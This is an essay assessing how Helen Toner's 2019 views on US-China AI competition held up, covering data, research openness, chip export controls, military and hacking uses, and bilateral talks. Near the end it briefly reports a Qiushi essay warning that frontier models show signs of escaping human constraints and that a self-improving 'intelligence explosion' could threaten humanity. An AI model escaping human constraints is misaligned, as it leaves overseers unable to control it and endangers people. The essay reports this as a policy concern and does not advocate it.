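People who expected China to win often called data "the new oil". Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, usually gets the credit for adding that China was the Saudi Arabia of data. The reasoning was that China's huge population and loose privacy rules let its companies collect more data, and because machine learning systems improve with more data, Chinese systems should end up better.

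Toner objected that oil can power many kinds of machine, but the data a system needs depends on its purpose. Records of what people buy help a company recommend products but do very little for a military that wants to interpret satellite images. She thought the most important systems for security would rarely use consumer data, and that the US had a "massive lead" in imagery from satellites and drones.

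This described most AI well in 2019, but language models have made it much less accurate. Developers first train a language model on an enormous mixture of text by having it predict the next fragment. To predict well, the model has to learn grammar, facts and some ability to reason. Developers then adapt it to particular jobs with far smaller sets of examples. The same text therefore helps with law, medicine and programming, which makes it much more like oil than Toner allowed.

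She had noticed the beginning of this change. On the podcast she said that transfer learning, which means training a system on one set of data and then using it on a different problem, was "getting better and better". She added that chat logs from huge numbers of consumers might help somewhat with understanding language. She offered both points as complications to her argument, and transfer learning soon became the normal way to build AI.

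Even so, China did not gain the advantage that Lee's phrase implied, so Toner's conclusion held up better than her reason for it. Much of the useful text was on the public web, where developers in either country could collect it, and far more of it was in English than in Chinese. Payment and shopping records were not much help. Sheehan and Zhuang even see an American advantage in data, because Google and Meta have larger and more varied global user bases than their Chinese rivals.

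Data now also depends partly on chips, because a company with enough computing power can produce some of its own training material. DeepSeek did this with R1's successful attempts at problems.

### Openness

Toner gave the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission two reasons not to treat AI research like missile technology. Researchers published almost everything, so containing any particular work would be extremely hard. They also wouldn't accept that their work needed containing, and the best might leave. She was particularly worried about the rule on "deemed exports", under which a US laboratory that lets a foreign national work on a controlled technology counts as exporting it.

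The US government never imposed broad limits on publishing AI research, so nobody has tested her prediction directly. American companies voluntarily became more secretive. The newsletter Analytics Drift reported Stanford's findings that average scores on an index of how much developers disclose fell from 58 to 40 in a year, and that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all stopped revealing the size of their training data. Of the 95 most notable models of 2025, 80 were released without their training code.

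This secrecy doesn't seem to have driven researchers away. Many of the 87 who stayed in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample moved from universities to companies over those six years, and 41 now work in American industry. That is some evidence against Toner's view of how researchers would react, though she was talking about government limits, and the companies could compensate with high pay and far more computing power. Restrictions on people have come closer to what she feared, but they have mainly reduced the number of researchers arriving, not caused those already there to leave.

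She was more clearly right that ideas are hard to contain, since OpenAI's secrecy about o1 did not stop DeepSeek from building R1.

Chinese companies have become the main suppliers of strong open-weight models. Sheehan and Zhuang reported that many American start-ups now build on Moonshot's Kimi or Alibaba's Qwen because these perform well and cost little. In 2019 Toner had described American openness as a strength, and by 2025 she wanted the US to recover some of it. In her second interview with 80,000 Hours, she said she had signed on to the ATOM Project, a campaign for better American open models. She made an exception for the most advanced models, which she thought developers should test for perhaps six to 18 months before releasing the weights. In 2019 she had already praised OpenAI for questioning complete openness, though she doubted that the government should lead the discussion.

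### Chips

Toner did not treat compute as a source of American advantage in either the 2019 podcast or her written testimony. According to CSET's summary, she stressed people and data in the testimony. Others had included compute, such as Ding, whose index had hardware as one of its four drivers and the one on which China was furthest behind. Toner later recalled that CSET was also studying chips that year, so her colleagues were working on the subject even though she left it out of her public argument.

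Compute became central because making language models larger, and training them on more text, kept improving them. A developer has to adjust billions of parameters over trillions of fragments of text, and the only practical way to do so is to link thousands of specialised chips together. Models that reason at length, or carry out long tasks as agents, then need a great deal more computing power every time someone uses them. Researchers also need chips to try out ideas, so a shortage slows research as well as training. This favours whoever can buy the most hardware. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, against $12.4 billion in China, according to Fortune. (Those figures leave out government money, which matters more in China.)

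In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for selling China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The rules resemble policies that Toner had opposed, but she had said that restrictions make sense when a technology can be restricted and researchers will go along with it. Chips are much easier to restrict than research, because they are physical objects, only a few companies can make the best ones, and two people can't both use the same chip at full capacity. Researchers' cooperation hardly matters here, because the rules don't stop anyone from publishing or force anyone to leave a laboratory.

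In 2025 Toner said the test of refusing to sell something is what the other side will do instead. Banning sales of light bulbs to a country would be pointless, since it could buy them from someone else. But only one company, based in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and they are so large that delivering one takes several jumbo jets. Toner thought the case for controlling this equipment was "really solid", because it would slow China's efforts to make its own chips and keep it dependent on American ones. She complained that the arguments over chips had distracted officials from enforcing the equipment controls properly.

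She was less sure about controls on the chips themselves, mainly because Washington kept changing its reasons for the controls. Officials first said they wanted to stop military uses and human rights abuses. Toner pointed out that a drone carries a small chip, not the large kind used in data centres, and that recognising faces or speech doesn't take a giant cluster either. Officials then said the controls would stop China from building very advanced AI, which she found the most sensible reason. Then David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, defined winning as a larger market share for American chips. Selling chips to China is a success by that definition, but a failure if the goal is to stop China from building very advanced AI. Without an agreed goal, she said, nobody could tell whether the policy was working.

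Defenders of the controls mostly hold the second view. CSIS, another Washington think tank, described them in testimony as a tool to influence "the trajectory of China's AI sector". Their case is strongest if Toner is right that ideas spread. She didn't think the US was on track to stop China from stealing its best models. If China can steal them, having the best model first gives the US only a brief advantage, but without enough chips China could not run as many copies or build the next model as quickly. The usual objection is that the controls push China to develop its own chip industry. Toner replied that Beijing had assumed since at least 2015 that it would have to do this. She thought the equipment controls had made little difference to its plans, and that the effect of the chip controls was more debatable.

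The effect of the controls is hard to judge. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a chip that Nvidia designed to fall just within the 2022 limits and Washington banned a year later. V3 is therefore stronger evidence of weak early rules and clever engineering than of whether strict controls would work. Chinese companies also got around the rules by renting time on Nvidia chips in other countries, so they never had to import them.

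A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close that route. The rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to an explanation that month by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely.

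If Moonshot is right, the effect on the US lead would be noticeable. Waiting 12 months between releases instead of six would add about three months to the company's average lag, because a model's lag grows until its successor arrives. Other Chinese companies might release models in the meantime, unless the same rule slows them too. The forecast comes from anonymous sources and covers only one company, and the rule is only weeks old. Still, Moonshot has plenty of good researchers, including a founder who trained in the US and then left, and it is reportedly worried about running short of chips.

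## What the two governments did: was it an arms race?

Toner's objection to the phrase "arms race" did not depend on how far behind China was. It came from her view of what kind of technology AI is, so the best test is what the two governments have done with it since. People who talk of an arms race usually mean one or more of three things:

- AI is mainly a weapon.
- Each country speeds up because of the other.
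- Whichever country is first gains a decisive lead.

In 2019 Toner argued that AI was much more than a weapon and that it was odd to ask who would get it first. She said less about whether each country was pushing the other to do more, and later evidence counts against her assessment most on that point.

### Nuclear weapons and electricity

Toner told Wiblin and Harris' listeners that nuclear weapons are about as discrete as a technology gets. A country either can build them or can't, and if it can, its rivals can ask how many it has and of which types, and plan accordingly. Nobody can take stock of AI this way, because the term covers many techniques that gradually improve software. Even the category of autonomous weapons is unclear, and Toner asked whether it includes land mines or automated missile defence systems.

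Toner thought electricity was a better comparison. It made electrically powered weapons possible, but it also changed how armies communicated, travelled and supplied themselves. Using it required infrastructure as well as appliances. She therefore found it strange to ask "who's going to get AI first?" and preferred to ask who would put it to widespread use, and how. For the Pentagon, she expected better handling of data to matter more in the long run than autonomous weapons. She also expected AI to reach the military's personnel and finance offices before drone swarms fought each other over the South China Sea.

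The electricity analogy doesn't settle whether being early matters. Wiblin suggested that rich countries probably electrified first and that this may have helped their colonial ambitions, so a head start could help a country even if everyone gets the technology eventually. He also pointed out that a good algorithm can reach millions of users very quickly, and Toner agreed. AI capabilities have also become easier to measure since then. A few frontier models are well ahead of the rest, so analysts can express China's lag in months. But a model's test scores still don't show what an army can do with it, so Toner's contrast between AI and warheads mostly holds.

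Others made a similar case that year. Elsa Kania, who specialised in the Chinese military, told the Future of Life Institute that the term "arms race" was misleading because AI is a general-purpose technology whose economic effects might well outweigh its military ones in the near term. In *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race*, Pascal and Hwang (2019) asked what the two countries were supposed to be racing toward, since the uses of machine learning range from recognising objects in pictures to composing symphonies.

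Pascal and Hwang were partly answering the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US government body that Eric Schmidt chaired. According to Elegant (2019), in *Collaborate or Isolate?*, the commission's interim report of November 2019 mentioned China more than 50 times. But the disagreement was limited, because the commission also wanted the US and China to work together on standards for responsible AI, and Pascal and Hwang wanted the US to stay ahead in military uses.

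### How much of it is military?

The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the AI Race" and declared in the first line that the US was racing for "global dominance". Yet most of the plan's measures were economic. According to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer, the administration wanted to remove regulations, build data centres faster and discourage states from regulating AI. It also wanted government agencies, especially the Department of Defense, to buy more AI.

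China's plans focus even more on the economy. The government's AI+ Initiative aims to spread AI through sectors such as manufacturing and healthcare. China's top economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, a comparison very close to Toner's own. She noticed in 2019 that Beijing's public messaging was almost entirely economic, but warned that it was hard to infer motives from messaging. Her caution was wise, because the Chinese military is also buying AI. In 2025 she told 80,000 Hours that her CSET colleagues had examined almost 3,000 Chinese military tenders for AI and found that the suppliers included universities and small new companies as well as the usual large state-owned ones.

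The American military has been buying too. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The Pentagon is now setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone programmes. DefenseScoop reported in December 2026 that an internal memo set 1 October 2027 as the target date for the command to begin operating.

A separate command for autonomous weapons makes them look more central than Toner expected. But she expected militaries to deploy them, and a start date eight years after the interview fits her point that the Pentagon is slow to buy new hardware.

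Toner still had doubts about AI on the battlefield in 2025. That spring, in the podcast interview *Helen Toner* on The Cognitive Revolution, she discussed a CSET paper on software that helps commanders make decisions. Her colleague Emmy Probasco, who led the work, had once operated Aegis, a system on US Navy ships that has automatically shot down missiles since the 1980s without deep learning. Toner saw the sense in a chatbot that could tell an officer where the nearest unit was and how many missiles it had. But companies' demonstrations also asked for three "non escalatory" courses of action, and she questioned how a language model could determine what would escalate a conflict. She also repeated her 2019 worry that an enemy would try to mislead the system.

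### Hacking

Her expectation about hacking has held up well. When the British and American governments tested Kimi K3 in 2026, the best US models they compared it with completed most of a simulated attack on a company network. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a May 2026 commentary, pointed out that Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had already found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, had warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale.

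It is less clear whether AI was used for hacking before it was used on the battlefield, as Toner predicted. By early 2025, a year before these findings, she was already describing AI decision aids that militaries were using or that companies were trying to sell to them.

The hacking results also complicate her larger argument. Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 are general models that can both write ordinary software and find holes in it, so the same product is a civilian tool and a potential weapon. AI is therefore more like a weapon than electricity was, and a government that builds up its civilian AI also adds to its military capability, whether or not it intends to.

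### Did each country speed up because of the other?

A month after the 80,000 Hours interview, Toner and Kania described a small example of this. In 2016 the Obama administration published a white paper on AI and a research plan. Kania thought China's 2017 plan was partly inspired by these documents and by the victory of AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, over a champion at the board game Go. Americans then became alarmed because China had an AI strategy and the US, after a change of president, seemed not to have one. Toner called this "a little bit farcical", and it was. But each government was reacting to the other, even if only with documents.

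Washington's reactions later became much more serious. In January 2025, Axios journalists who had spoken to President Biden's senior officials concluded that the administration had planned all its moves on AI around staying ahead of China. The controls on chip exports were the most forceful of these moves. After DeepSeek released R1 that month, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, spoke of AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, 2026). David Sacks said R1 proved that Trump had been right to cancel Biden's executive order on AI.

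There is less evidence that Beijing speeds up because of Washington. Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most intellectual work. The AI+ Initiative doesn't mention AGI, according to Transformer, and in the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 the government promised only to "explore development paths" towards it. Transformer added that Beijing had not pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state effort would require. That last point is weak, since Washington also leaves the work to private companies.

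Toner's colleagues William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang think China is pursuing both AGI and practical applications. Toner agreed in 2025, but she doubted that China's leaders were "all-in" on AGI the way DeepSeek or the top American companies were. She didn't think the US government was either. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan argued that Chinese developers were competing along "other axes of progress", namely efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines.

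The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two "barely controlled" races, one between a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers. He is probably right to separate them. If China stopped developing AI tomorrow, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still compete with each other, so the speed of American AI development is poor evidence of an arms race between governments.

The companies have also done a lot to promote the idea of a race with China. In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later decided this was a sales pitch. In its suggestions for the Trump administration's Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including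 looser copyright rules for training data.

Toner said much the same to The Cognitive Revolution. "Gotta beat China" was the one thing people in Washington could agree on, she said, so companies used it to ask for contracts and to argue against regulation. What companies say about China may still be true, but their motives are a reason to check it, and checking Altman's claims would have been worthwhile.

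"Arms race" was a poor description in 2019, but it may have become accurate because people acted on it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has studied the race narrative with Transformer's writer, calls the race for a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, saw how this might happen at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant complained that the plan's first line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures.

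The prophecy has largely come true for American policy. Two administrations have justified major decisions by the need to stay ahead of China, and those decisions affect Chinese companies whether or not the original fear was sound. It is harder to say whether the prophecy has come true for the two militaries. Both are buying more AI, but there is little public evidence that one side's purchases caused the other's, and a strict definition of an arms race requires that link. The term "arms race" is more accurate than it was in 2019, though it still describes the Pentagon better than AI as a whole.

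### Talks between the two governments

In September 2025 Toner told 80,000 Hours that the US and Chinese governments were "barely talking at all". American diplomats had become sceptical after a 2015 agreement in which Xi Jinping promised Barack Obama that China would stop stealing companies' trade secrets. The consensus, she said, was that the thefts resumed within months. The two governments held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, but the US sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who specialised in handling Americans and knew almost nothing about AI.

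She gave another reason in ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*: the two countries did not agree on "what the problem is". Even the Chinese organisers of a discussion she had attended disagreed about whether to focus on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) or on broader questions of development.

Her description of the two governments soon went out of date. Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the September meeting, Axios reported that the US had announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. By November, according to Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*, the two governments were moving forward with both.

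The Shenzhen meeting produced less that can be verified. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), reported that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account was that AI should stay "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

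Chinese officials' public language has changed as well. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. A single essay does not establish policy, but this one differs greatly from the almost entirely economic messaging of 2019 and suggests that some of the groundwork Toner found missing in 2025 now exists.

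None of this shows that the two countries have stopped competing. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) judged in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, published a week before the Washington meeting, that neither was ready to slow down. The US and the Soviet Union also negotiated over nuclear weapons during an arms race. They could count each other's missiles, but Toner's argument implies that promises about AI will be much harder to verify. An inspector can't easily tell whether a human made a decision or only approved what the software suggested.

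The meetings do count against her 2019 remark that AI was only one part of a wider rivalry and sometimes took up more of the discussion than it deserved. AI is now a much larger part of the rivalry than it was then. JPMorganChase exaggerated, though, when it told clients in *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) that AI was becoming "the whole ballgame", since Taiwan and trade are still unresolved.

### Is there a finish line?

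The most serious case for a race is that AI may soon improve itself. Each version would help build the next one faster, so a small lead could quickly become an enormous one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the "The Free World Must Prevail" section of *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the free world's survival was at stake. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues more moderately that democracies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party because AI will soon be powerful enough to enable repression on an unprecedented scale and alter the balance of power between countries.

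Critics reply that the race has no single end point. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that rivals would copy AGI, and points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. A commentator for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, added that Chinese laboratories were close enough to follow an American breakthrough unless it gave an immediate, decisive advantage.

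That exception matters most, because the effect of a lag depends on how fast AI is improving. Toner gave ChinaTalk the example of an automated researcher that makes ten years of progress in six months. At that rate, a Chinese laboratory five months behind would lack more than eight years of progress at the old pace. If AI kept improving as it does now, the same laboratory would lack only five months of progress, which would be a commercial problem but probably not a military catastrophe. So the comparison with the nuclear monopoly reassures only people who already doubt that progress will suddenly accelerate.

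Toner doubts that the US and China are in an AI race, though not strongly. She told 80,000 Hours that she was happy to say the two countries were competing, but that a race needs a finish line, and it was "not at all clear" that AI had one. She accepted that self-improving AI could create one. Her best guess was that progress would stay "jagged", with AI excellent at some tasks and surprisingly poor at others, which would make a sudden takeoff less likely. She worried that people who assume the winner takes everything will accept risks they would otherwise refuse.

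Policymakers can also worry about China's AI without believing in a race with a finish line. In a September report for CNAS (2026), Daniel Remler called China's advanced AI a significant and growing threat to American security, but still urged policymakers to stop thinking in terms of a race. A Chinese model that can help an attacker is dangerous whether it is the best in the world or the tenth best. Remler's approach would have suited Toner's 2019 argument because it focuses on what each system can do and who might use it.

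By 2026 Toner was paying more attention to the growing use of AI to develop AI, which could prove her wrong. It was one of her subjects in February, when she went on CNN to discuss what CSET's *AI Race Making a “Hindenburg-Style Disaster” a Real Risk* (2026) called the "accelerating global AI race". (The wording is CSET's, so it doesn't show that she had accepted the term.) In September Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. But if the share keeps rising at anything like that speed, "who's going to get AI first?" will be a much less strange question than it was in 2019.
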